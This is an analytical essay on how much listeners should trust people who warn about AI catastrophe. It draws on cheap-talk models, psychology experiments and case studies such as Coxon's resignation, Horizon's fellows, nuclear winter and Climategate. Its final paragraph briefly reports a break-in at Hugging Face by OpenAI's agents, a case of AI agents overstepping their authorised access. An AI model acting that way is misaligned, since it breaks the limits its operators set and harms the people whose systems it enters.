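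A legislator who allows for the advocate's bias may hear "one in ten" and "one in five" as the same message, however carefully she worked out the difference. He learns more when she says "low", which narrows the danger to a range of 0.3, than when she says "high", which leaves a range of 0.7. The bias b can come from concern for others as well as from greed. A lobbyist who cares deeply about future generations wants stricter rules than the legislator does, and in this model he has to discount her claims as he would those of a company with the same b. Shulman and Thornley's proposal that longtermists commit themselves to ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce b, if he could be sure they meant it.

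Distrust can sustain itself even when two people want exactly the same thing. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on cheap talk, shared interests make full honesty possible but don't guarantee it. If a legislator ignores everything an advocate says, the advocate has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she doesn't, he is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this "babbling".

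Real warnings are rarely pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one extreme and information that a speaker can withhold but not falsify at the other. A hacking test that a government institute can repeat is close to the latter, while a researcher's statement that she lies awake worrying about superintelligence is close to cheap talk.

Speaking in public can also make a message more believable. Blume and colleagues describe a result by Farrell and Gibbons in which a sender who would mislead each of two audiences in private sometimes tells the truth when addressing both, because she would lose with one what she gained from the other by lying. An AI company might want customers to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it poses little danger. It is harder for the company to exaggerate or play down the model's power in a single public statement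 to both, although a company that cares much more about one audience will still be tempted to.

### Reputation

The legislator in Crawford and Sobel's model knows how biased the advocate is. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers a listener who does not know the speaker's motives and has to judge them from what she does. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, but a dishonest speaker may do the same to build a reputation and later use it to mislead the listener.

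Suppose the legislator initially thinks the advocate is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. Suppose also that sincere advocates are always accurate about matters he can check, while strategic ones exaggerate half the time. After three accurate reports, he should think there is an 89% chance that she is sincere, and her warning of catastrophe would then raise his credence that it will happen from 5% to 14%. But a strategic advocate who was saving her exaggeration for the vote that mattered would have given the same three accurate reports, so he can't use the record to tell her from a sincere one.

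Doubt about an advocate's motives is a particular problem for warnings of extinction, because exaggeration is hard to expose. A weather forecaster who misleads people about tomorrow's rain will be found out the next day, so she seldom gains by it. An advocate who exaggerates the chance of extinction can always say that the danger is still to come, or that her warning helped prevent it. Her accurate claims about hacking or job losses are some evidence of honesty, but a strategic advocate would also take care to be accurate on those subjects, because claims about them can be checked.

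### People who left

A warning is more credible when it comes with a costly signal, an act that a sincere speaker would find worth the sacrifice and an insincere one usually would not. Suppose that one in ten sincere researchers, but only one in a hundred strategic ones, would give up their shares in order to warn the public. A listener who starts at even odds should conclude from the sacrifice that there is a 91% chance the researcher is sincere. The warning then raises his credence in the danger to 15%, rather than the 7.7% it would reach without the sacrifice.

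Geoffrey Hinton is the most eminent person to have left, but he did not give up much by resigning from Google in 2023, when he was 75 and near the end of his career. Leaving mainly removed a reason to doubt him, since he no longer had to consider how his remarks would affect his employer. Telling the world that your life's work may end in disaster must be unpleasant, but calling your own invention dangerously powerful can also be flattering, so the warning is not wholly against his interest.

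Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is a better example of a costly signal. Alexander writes that he refused to sign a clause forbidding him to criticise the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. The signal is his willingness to risk the money, whether or not he eventually lost it. Somebody who had no intention of criticising OpenAI would have signed and kept the shares. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he wanted to be free to speak, but weaker evidence that he really puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, because someone who merely resented gagging clauses might have done the same.

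Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there and two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he said the money barely affected his decision. He could have waited for shares to vest and then given the same warning, so it is hard to see the resignation as a plan to get rich.

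Journalists quickly treated this as better evidence than earlier resignations. Mills wrote that researchers who had left Google over safety did so "presumably after their stock vested". By the next day, NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* had dropped the "presumably" and said most of them had cashed out first. The comparison may be right, but it depends on a guess about other people's finances. Coxon's sacrifice also has to be weighed against the attention it brought, since the posts drew more than 170 million views and a person who wanted fame might have thought that worth the money.

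Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Reich suggested he would have more moral credibility if he gave the money away. Coxon agreed, but said that Reich could also stop asking the question. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that, after several days of ridicule online, Coxon promised to donate the shares' entire value to AI safety organisations, without specifying which.

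The shares may not have given him a motive to exaggerate. He wants political action to slow the AI companies down, which would probably make OpenAI worth less, so in that sense he was arguing against his own interest while he held the shares. But if frightening talk raises valuations, as those who call the warnings advertising claim, he would have gained from any alarm that did not lead to action. His promise to donate is weaker evidence of sincerity than his resignation, because he made it under pressure that would have moved an insincere person too, and it costs him nothing until he donates.

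Two critics have also questioned how spontaneous his campaign was. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* describes an investigation by Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley. Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had worked with Coxon on media appearances, citing two people familiar with the matter and an email that sought to book him for an interview on 9 September. When Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he had answered, "Not at all." Sincere and strategic campaigners are about equally likely to use a publicist, so using one should hardly change anyone's opinion of him. An untrue denial would be more serious, but the email concerned an interview the day after he resigned, and he may have thought the question was about planning the resignation. Neither he nor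 the firm had commented when Pirate Wires published.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but alleges that he belonged to an organised movement of people who fear AI before he joined either company. Goertzel has his own interests, since he develops AI himself. If Goertzel is right, Coxon's sincerity becomes more credible but his testimony becomes less informative. A researcher who joined a laboratory unworried and left terrified has presumably seen something alarming there, whereas one who was already terrified might have given the same warning whatever he saw.

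### What a sacrifice cannot show

Giving up money shows that a person believes something, not that the belief is correct. In the model, a sacrifice can at most make the listener certain that the speaker is sincere, which limits the listener's credence to 19.1%. The limit would be the same if Coxon had given up ten times as much.

To raise his estimate further, the listener needs a reason to think that the speaker judges danger well. Suppose a sincere speaker with poor judgement warns 90% of the time when a danger is real, but also 60% of the time when it is not. Even if the listener is certain that she is sincere, her warning raises his estimate of the probability of danger only from 5% to 7.3%. A warning from the speaker in the original example would raise it slightly more, even if he thought there was a 50% chance that the speaker was a fraud.

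Prospect complains that journalists assumed the people making the technology "surely know best". It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wants many kinds of expertise to counter the companies' power. Coxon spent his three years in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. That experience qualifies him to say how fast the models are improving and how their makers talk in private. It less clearly qualifies him to say what a superhuman system would do, and perhaps nothing does. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. Admitting this weakened his story, so it gives some reason to believe the rest of what he said.

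### Carbon footprints

Psychologists have tested how real audiences respond to messengers they have reason to doubt, mostly with climate scientists. In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber had 3,646 Americans read about a talk by a distinguished climate researcher. He advised the audience to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Someone then asked how much energy he used at home. In one version he had a modest house and efficient appliances, and in the other a large house, a high energy bill and no efficient appliances.

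Participants rated the researcher's credibility on a scale from −1 to +1. The frugal researcher averaged 0.51 and the extravagant one 0.07. An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Statements about climate researchers’ carbon footprints affect their credibility*, found averages of 0.55 and 0.00 in the same situation. In the 2019 study, support for five of the six policies was also about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the extravagant researcher recommended them. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07 points and could have been chance.

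The loss of credibility is less irrational than it looks. The scale averages six statements, one of which is that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice. Anyone who had read about the large house should disagree with that. If participants had moved from strong agreement to strong disagreement on this statement alone, the gap would have been 0.33, three-quarters of what Attari and colleagues found. Another statement is that his advocacy is sincere, and a high energy bill is some evidence against that too. Only about half the statements concern his authority or the quality of his advice.

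The effect on policy support is harder to justify, since a carbon tax works equally well whoever recommends it. But participants may have relied on the extravagant researcher to judge whether the tax works. The model predicts that they would be no less supportive than people who had never heard him speak. Attari and colleagues did not include such a group, so their results cannot show whether he reduced support for the policy or merely failed to increase it.

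They also report that credibility and support are correlated. Among participants who rated the researcher's credibility above 0.75, 69 of 81 supported the carbon tax, while 26 of the 34 who rated it below −0.5 opposed the tax. Some of this correlation probably arises because people who already like a carbon tax tend to think well of someone who recommends one. The random assignment of houses gives a better estimate of the messenger's effect, which was 0.2 points.

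In a second study, 1,772 participants found researchers described as having cut their flying or home energy use, even partly, about as credible as those who had always lived modestly. Coxon may therefore recover much of the credibility he lost at Stanford if he gives the money away. Under the model, however, people should be slower to forgive, because a speaker who reforms only after criticism may be doing so to win them back.

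### Scientists who campaign

A speaker's carbon footprint can make him seem insincere, while activism can make him seem too committed to his cause. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked 491 Americans to read profiles of two environmental scientists. One identified as a climate activist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians. The other shared findings with the public "as a neutral expert".

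Participants rated the activist scientist 5.44 out of 7 for competence and the scientist who explicitly claimed to be neutral 5.65, a small difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They also rated the activist slightly more hypocritical, by 0.10 standard deviations, but no less honest or sincere. They agreed with the two about equally, at 5.35 and 5.43, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the difference in how the two were rated may reflect how much people like the claim of neutrality.

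In a second study, 636 people compared a scientist whom police had arrested for blocking trains with one who taught and did research. They saw the arrested scientist as less competent and more hypocritical, and they trusted the whole research field less. Risking arrest is a sign of belief, so the arrest should have made the scientist seem more sincere, but perhaps it also made people wonder whether someone that committed could still assess evidence fairly. Thürmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which college students worried more about climate change after reading about an arrested scientist, who lost no credibility with them. Those students were left-leaning and already sympathetic, so an arrest may persuade people who share the scientist's views but put off others.

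Advocacy without protest seems to do even less harm. A 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, the best known on scientists who recommend policies, found no consistent loss of credibility for the scientist and none for climate scientists in general, according to Thürmer and colleagues. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, notes that scientists keep their credibility particularly when they recommend widely accepted measures, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions. Attari and colleagues found that recommending nuclear power or population control reduced credibility slightly, by about 0.07 points on their scale.

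What a scientist recommends can affect how credible they seem. *Controversy matters* tested op-eds by scientists and found that a climate scientist was more credible when suggesting an education campaign than when giving information alone. This advantage disappeared when the scientist recommended regulations or mandates. Participants read only a short extract and saw no rebuttal. An AI researcher might gain some trust by proposing more safety research, but probably not by proposing a halt to development.

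In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) tested 2,856 Americans and found no sign that scientists lost credibility by joining a protest instead of only endorsing it. They also found little sign that joining or endorsing increased support for climate policies. The study did not include a scientist who did neither, so it cannot show whether endorsement itself reduces credibility.

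None of these experiments is about AI companies. People may forgive a climate scientist's political motive for marching more readily than a company's financial motive for warning about its own product. Most participants also had views about climate change already, so a single messenger was less likely to change them. Someone hearing about extinction from AI for the first time may rely more on what they think of the speaker.

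### Where people depart from the model

In the model, trust in the speaker and belief in the message move together, because the listener's only information is that somebody warned him. In the experiments, trust fell much more than belief. The extravagant researcher's credibility dropped by 22% of the scale, while support for his policies dropped by only about 5% of its scale. Participants who thought the activist less competent agreed with her almost as much as other participants did. Most people seem to judge the messenger and the message fairly separately, at least on a familiar subject.

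People also condemn inconsistency more than the model can explain. Jillian Jordan and colleagues argued in 2017 that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation falsely implies that they don't do what they condemn. Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their own conduct. They did not think badly of hypocrites who admitted to doing what they condemned, but admitting to an unrelated fault did not help.

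The chief executive in Soares's example, who says that every AI company should ideally shut down and admits that he is racing anyway, is an admitted hypocrite of this kind. Coxon was also one at Stanford, and people on social media still mocked him, though online ridicule is a poor measure of general opinion. Coxon also made the admission only when Reich pressed him, after two months of public warnings. The researcher in the carbon footprint experiment likewise answered truthfully when asked about his house, and this did not help him. An admission may help only if it comes before listeners have formed a flattering impression of the speaker.

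Some listeners also respond to the same event in opposite ways. Thürmer and colleagues describe a survey around the 2017 March for Science in which American liberals thought better of scientists after the march and conservatives thought worse of them. This split is compatible with Bayes' rule if the two groups already disagreed about why scientists march. An AI researcher's resignation could divide people similarly, with some seeing it as a sacrifice and others as a publicity campaign.

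### What disclosure buys

An advocate who discloses a motive at the start usually makes her warning less persuasive right away. Suppose the legislator would otherwise have assumed that she was sincere, and that learning about her shares or her wider aims lowers his confidence in her sincerity to even odds. Her warning then raises his estimate of the risk to 7.7% instead of 19.1%. She is better off saying nothing if he never finds out. If he does find out and concludes that she was strategic all along, his estimate returns to 5% and he may reconsider everything else she has told him.

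A speaker who discloses her interests can recover some of the weight her warning loses to doubt about her motives, because disclosure is evidence of sincerity. If sincere speakers volunteer their interests 80% of the time and strategic ones 20% of the time, a listener who starts at even odds that she is sincere should move to 80% when she discloses hers. Her warning then raises his estimate of the risk to about 12%. This works only if disclosure is voluntary. Everyone who sells shares has to list the risks, so listing them in a prospectus isn't evidence of sincerity.

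In Thürmer and colleagues' study, activist researchers whose profiles said they saw no strong divide between their research and their activism were rated a fifth of a point lower for competence on a seven-point scale, but not measurably lower for honesty. An advocate who tells a legislator that she fears extinction, before making her case about something else, might at first lose a similar amount of credibility. She might also lose more, because most people find a fear of extinction stranger than a habit of attending rallies.

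An advocate remains biased after she discloses her bias. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the legislator knows exactly how biased the advocate is, and she can still tell him only whether the danger is high or low. To convey anything more precise, she has to give him evidence he can check, or persuade someone who wants weaker rules than he does to confirm it.

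## Cases in which advocates' motives came into question

Real advocates' motives usually come into question during a political fight, when a recession or a lobbying campaign may also be moving opinion. This makes the effect of doubts about their motives harder to isolate than in an experiment, where a researcher can describe a climate scientist as having a bigger house and keep everything else about him the same.

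If an advocate turns out to have said something false, listeners have a reason to doubt her facts. If she turns out to have an undisclosed interest, such as shares in a company that would gain from her proposal, they have a reason to doubt her judgement. If she turns out to have an undisclosed larger aim, like Clara, who talks about teenagers because she wants auditors inside AI companies, listeners wonder what she will ask for next.

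### Musk's company and Hendrycks's shares

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In April reporters found a Nevada business filing that listed Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, as director of X.AI Corporation, founded on 9 March. According to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, he had formed what looked like a rival to OpenAI in the weeks before he signed. Fortune (2023) adds that he had reportedly acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project by then. A pause by the leading developers would have given a newcomer six months to catch up.

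The filing was public, but people who read the letter had no reason to look for it. Starting xAI does not prove that Musk signed the letter in bad faith, since some people who fear AI also build it. The closest thing to a reply from Musk came second-hand from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and became an adviser to xAI. He told Time that Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race".

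The letter had not persuaded any leading laboratory to pause by the time the filing surfaced, so the news about Musk cannot explain that failure. The news may have made the letter easier to dismiss, but no survey seems to have tested this. It did not stop other warnings, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction the next month.

Hendrycks faced a similar charge a year later. The lobbying arm of his Center co-sponsored SB 1047, and he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. On 19 July 2024, three days after Gray Swan's public launch, Sanjana Friedman reported in Pirate Wires (2024) that the company's products seemed well placed to supply the auditing data the bill would require. She called this "what could be a significant conflict of interest".

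Gray Swan replied that it was not and would not become a compliance auditing company, and that its business did not depend on the bill. This does not fully answer the charge, because a firm can also profit from an audit law by selling tools to auditors. But the company also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake, to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict, and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, put the stake's value at about $20 million. Equity in a newly launched company is hard to price, so the true figure could be very different.

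Hendrycks's divestment was costly, which suggests sincerity, but he divested only after the complaint, so it is weaker evidence of what he was thinking while the bill was being developed. His supporters took it as proof of good character, and according to Astral Codex Ten, it helped give him a reputation for being "incorruptible".

The complaint may have reduced goodwill toward the bill, but nobody has shown that it changed a vote. The timing also makes it doubtful that the complaint caused the bill's defeat. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, after the complaint and before Newsom's veto, and attacks on the supporters' motives had begun earlier. Fortune (2024) described one on 15 July, in which Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, mocked a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism. Other opponents, such as the investor Marc Andreessen and the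 AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, objected that the bill would stifle innovation, according to Fortune (2024).

### Donor-funded fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was using a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

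Critics charged that the advocates had an interest in a licensing system, which might protect companies such as Anthropic from competitors. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, whose president is married to Open Philanthropy's former chief executive. Critics also charged that the advocates' larger aim was to focus Congress on extinction at the expense of bias, copyright and privacy. "It's all kind of hidden," said Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University.

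In its 2021 call for the first fellows, Open Philanthropy named itself as the funder and said that fellows in Congress would help with "drafting legislation". It lists the $2,869,940 grant on its website. However, in the call, Open Philanthropy described its concern as the "long-term societal impacts" of technology and did not mention catastrophe. According to a later document found by Politico, the programme would consider people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also valued ideological diversity. Horizon says it does not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks. A senator who had read the 2021 call would have known who was paying the fellow, but might still have been surprised by the funder's main concern.

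In Politico's account, the clearest attempt at secrecy came from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, not from Horizon. He sent a proposal for licensing AI to several people at another group of policy organisations, told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked them to keep it and his name "off the public internet". RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, said he made the request because the document was not final. That is an ordinary reason, but it is less convincing because he was already using the draft to persuade Congress.

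The replies about money were stronger. Moskovitz promised to give any return on his Anthropic investment to philanthropy. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones, although many experts disputed this. Jack Clark of Anthropic had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition counts against the view that the network was promoting licences on Anthropic's behalf.

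Two months later, Politico reported that AI companies were also helping to fund congressional fellows. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six new AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's money, and Horizon gave $150,000. A former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft and OpenAI had proposed the programme. Like Open Philanthropy, the companies said they had no part in choosing fellows. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, criticised both programmes as conflicts of interest, so he was not objecting to one side's beliefs.

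Outlets with very different politics took up the first report. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) treated the fellows as agents of Silicon Valley. The Daily Caller News Foundation, on the right, described their funder as a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the charge in 2025.

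No poll of legislators or their staff shows whether they trusted Horizon's fellows less. Horizon still received more than $11 million in grants in 2024, nearly as much as the year before, according to tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Most of this came through the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which do not have to name the donors whose money they pass on. In that respect, outsiders now know less about who funds Horizon than they did when Politico objected.

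Congress became less receptive to warnings of catastrophe for a time. Representative Ted Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, was not convinced a year later that Congress had to crack down on it. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* attributes the change in Congress to a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia, Andreessen's firm and the billionaire Charles Koch. This is also a reporter's judgement about cause, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that Horizon's funding changed Lieu's mind.

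A newer accusation is closer to Clara's case. In April 2026 The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, alleged that staff at the Center for AI Safety had founded a group called Humans First to make AI safety appealing to conservatives, and that the same network was using child safety as a "Trojan horse". It says NBC News confirmed who the founders were. David Sacks shared the story in a post with more than 21 million views. The Dossier also claims that the founders then "retreated further into the background", but it is their accuser and quotes no reply from Humans First. If the account is right, conservative supporters had good reason to feel misled, though nobody seems to have asked them whether they did.

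Other accusations rest on much less evidence. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* links the organisers of a July 2026 open letter to effective altruism through old jobs, forum accounts and donations. These ties suggest that many of the organisers knew one another, but they do not show a hidden aim, because the letter openly asked the government to slow AI down.

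### Nuclear winter

Critics have used some advocates' well-known larger aims to dismiss their science. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan announced that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block out the sun and freeze much of the planet for months. According to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, he said he wished it were "only a ghost story". Sagan and four colleagues published the calculations in *Science* that December.

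Sagan openly wanted to end the arms race. He had told colleagues on a space mission that he would be busy "saving the world from nuclear holocaust", according to Smithsonian Magazine, and he set out the policy implications in *Foreign Affairs* that winter. In the same article, a friend of the authors says that Sagan contributed little of the science and that the team needed his fame to get through the controversy.

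Critics objected that publicity for the nuclear winter theory had come before the paper. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) said such an arrangement was more consistent with stock-market manipulation or "disguised political purposes" than with honest inquiry. Seitz's *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (1986), published in *The Wall Street Journal*, declared the theory dead. The word "disguised" was unfair to Sagan, though less so to the scientists as a group. Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988) describes the proponents as claiming the authority of science and distancing themselves from political motives, while a few of them campaigned on the results. Martin finds that the critics claimed the same authority.

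The attacks did not stop officials from taking the nuclear winter theory seriously. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences largely agreed with Sagan in December 1984, and the Pentagon accepted the theory as valid in March 1985, according to news broadcasts collected by Retro Report. President Reagan also cited the scientists. A congressman concluded that America should therefore build fewer weapons, but this did not follow from the physics alone, and the Pentagon could accept the theory without agreeing with Sagan's politics.

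Seitz's article came later, and research eventually faded. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) dates the decline to the end of the Cold War, when nuclear war between the superpowers seemed less likely, so the decline can be explained without the critics. Scientists' interest revived in the 2000s because of India and Pakistan. Nobody appears to have measured whether the dispute reduced public trust in the authors, but it did lose them some support among natural allies. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on the hostile blog WattsUpWithThat, quotes the president of the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group, who called the publicity campaign "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory".

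### The climate emails

The best data on trust come from a scandal over climate scientists' alleged falsehoods. In November 2009 someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia and posted more than a thousand of the scientists' emails and documents. In one email Phil Jones, head of the university's climate research unit, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline" in temperatures suggested by some tree rings. Critics said scientists had doctored their results and suppressed research they disliked. Jones and his American colleague Michael Mann replied that critics had taken the words out of context, and official inquiries cleared both men.

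Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and The Loss of Trust*, compared a survey of 2,164 Americans in autumn 2008 with one of 1,001 at the end of 2009, about a month after the Climategate story reached the mainstream press. The share who trusted scientists on global warming fell by nine points, to 74%, and the share who thought warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%.

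Only 29% of Americans had heard of the email scandal, and about a quarter had followed it at all. Of those who had followed it, 53% said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43% said it had made no difference, and 5% said it had raised their trust. Roughly one American in eight therefore reported losing trust because of the emails.

Some 80% of conservatives who followed the story said they trusted scientists less, compared with 9% of liberals. The best predictor of lost trust was an individualistic outlook, which tends to go with suspicion of government action, followed by conservative ideology. Leiserowitz and colleagues compare the emails to a Rorschach test, since people saw in them what they already believed. But these figures come from fewer than 300 people reporting their own change of mind. A conservative who had never trusted climate scientists might well have ticked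 "much less trust" to express his opinion of them.

Even so, the fall extended beyond people who were already hostile. About 83% of Americans had trusted scientists on the subject in 2008, and they must have included many conservatives. People can be politically inclined to oppose climate policy without having rejected the evidence, and those who still trusted the scientists were probably the ones a climate campaigner most needed to keep.

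Leiserowitz and colleagues are cautious about what caused the decline. Unemployment had risen from 6.6% to about 10%, television coverage of climate change had shrunk, and the December of the second survey was unusually cold and snowy. More importantly, other polls had found belief in warming falling months before anybody saw the emails, so the scandal may have deepened the decline but cannot have started it. Two other polls, taken two weeks apart in 2009 with identical wording, found an 11% drop in trust in what scientists say about the environment. Other factors had less time to change between these polls, but different organisations ran them, which could account for some of the drop.

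Others at the time disagreed about how much damage the emails had done. Ralph Cicerone, president of the National Academy of Sciences, claimed that the loss of confidence was spreading to other fields, according to ENN's *Confidence in Scientists Dropping as Result of "Climategate"*. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick told colleagues they were "overreacting" and said a sharp fall in regard for climate scientists was very unlikely (Big Think). He based this on 30 years of experience with public opinion rather than a new survey. By May 2011, trust in scientists was at 76% and belief in warming was at 64%. Belief had recovered about half of its loss, while trust had recovered very little, if any.

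Expertise did not seem to stop people from interpreting the Climategate emails politically. Maibach, Witte and Wilson, in *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, found that weather presenters who had followed the story gave climate scientists an average trust score of 2.8, compared with 3.2 among those who had not. Ideology predicted negative reactions, but professional certification did not. Presenters who already distrusted climate scientists may have been more likely to follow the story, so the emails may not have caused the whole difference.

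### Advice against masks

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended masks only for sick people and their carers. In April 2020 it recommended cloth masks for everyone. Officials had been open about the mask shortage. In February the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying both that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist, confirmed in June that shortages had been a concern. Many people now remember the early advice as a lie to save masks for hospitals. Whether it was a lie depends on whether officials believed at the time that masks did not protect the public, and their concern about supply does not settle that.

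Little evidence supports commentators' frequent claim that the reversal destroyed trust in public health agencies. *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* analysed roughly a thousand comments on the CDC's Facebook page, about 7% of which expressed fury that the agency had contradicted itself. People who comment on such a page are hardly typical, and the study did not measure their trust before the reversal.

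The angry commenters were not opponents of masks, though. Many had decided for themselves that masks were necessary and resented having been told otherwise. One wrote of starting to wear a mask because "red flags went up" when the government called masks unnecessary. If an AI company played down a danger and later reversed itself, the people who had been most worried might also be the angriest.

### Which exposures did most damage

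| Case | Kind of exposure | Effect that somebody measured |
|---|---|---|
| Musk and the pause letter | Undisclosed interest | None |
| Hendrycks and Gray Swan | Alleged conflict of interest, which he gave up | None on trust |
| Horizon's fellows | Alleged interest and larger aim, both partly public | None on trust, and grants continued |
| Humans First | Undisclosed larger aim, by its accuser's account | None |
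| Nuclear winter | Larger aim that Sagan stated openly | None on trust |
| Climate emails | Alleged false statements, which inquiries rejected | Trust down nine points, with several possible causes |
| Mask advice | Possibly a false statement | Angry comments on one page |

These cases suggest that charges of falsehood, hidden interest and hidden aim differ in how easily an advocate can answer them. An inquiry can examine an allegedly false statement, although the inquiries into the emails did not restore trust quickly. An advocate can sell a financial interest, as Hendrycks did within weeks, but she has no comparable way to get rid of a larger aim, particularly one she still has. That may be why the accusation against Horizon has outlasted the one against Gray Swan, though another reason is that Horizon is still placing fellows, while SB 1047 failed. The cases cannot show whether a falsehood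 does more harm than a hidden interest or aim, because only one includes a proper measure of trust, and the scientists in that case had not falsified anything.

In the climate case, where the data are fairly good, trust fell mainly among people on one political side. In other cases, some of the sharpest criticism came from people who shared part of the advocate's cause. Venkatasubramanian wants AI regulated, the Council for a Livable World wanted fewer nuclear weapons, and the Facebook commenters wanted masks.

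Attacks on motives have been especially fierce since the summer of 2026. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and that a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families". Yet polls collected by TheZvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development and that 64% thought it could threaten humanity's survival. The attacks may still have reduced support, because the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and Coxon's resignation had pushed opinion the other way. The pollsters also asked about AI, not about the people who warn of it, so a respondent could want AI slowed down and still distrust every organisation that campaigns for a slowdown.
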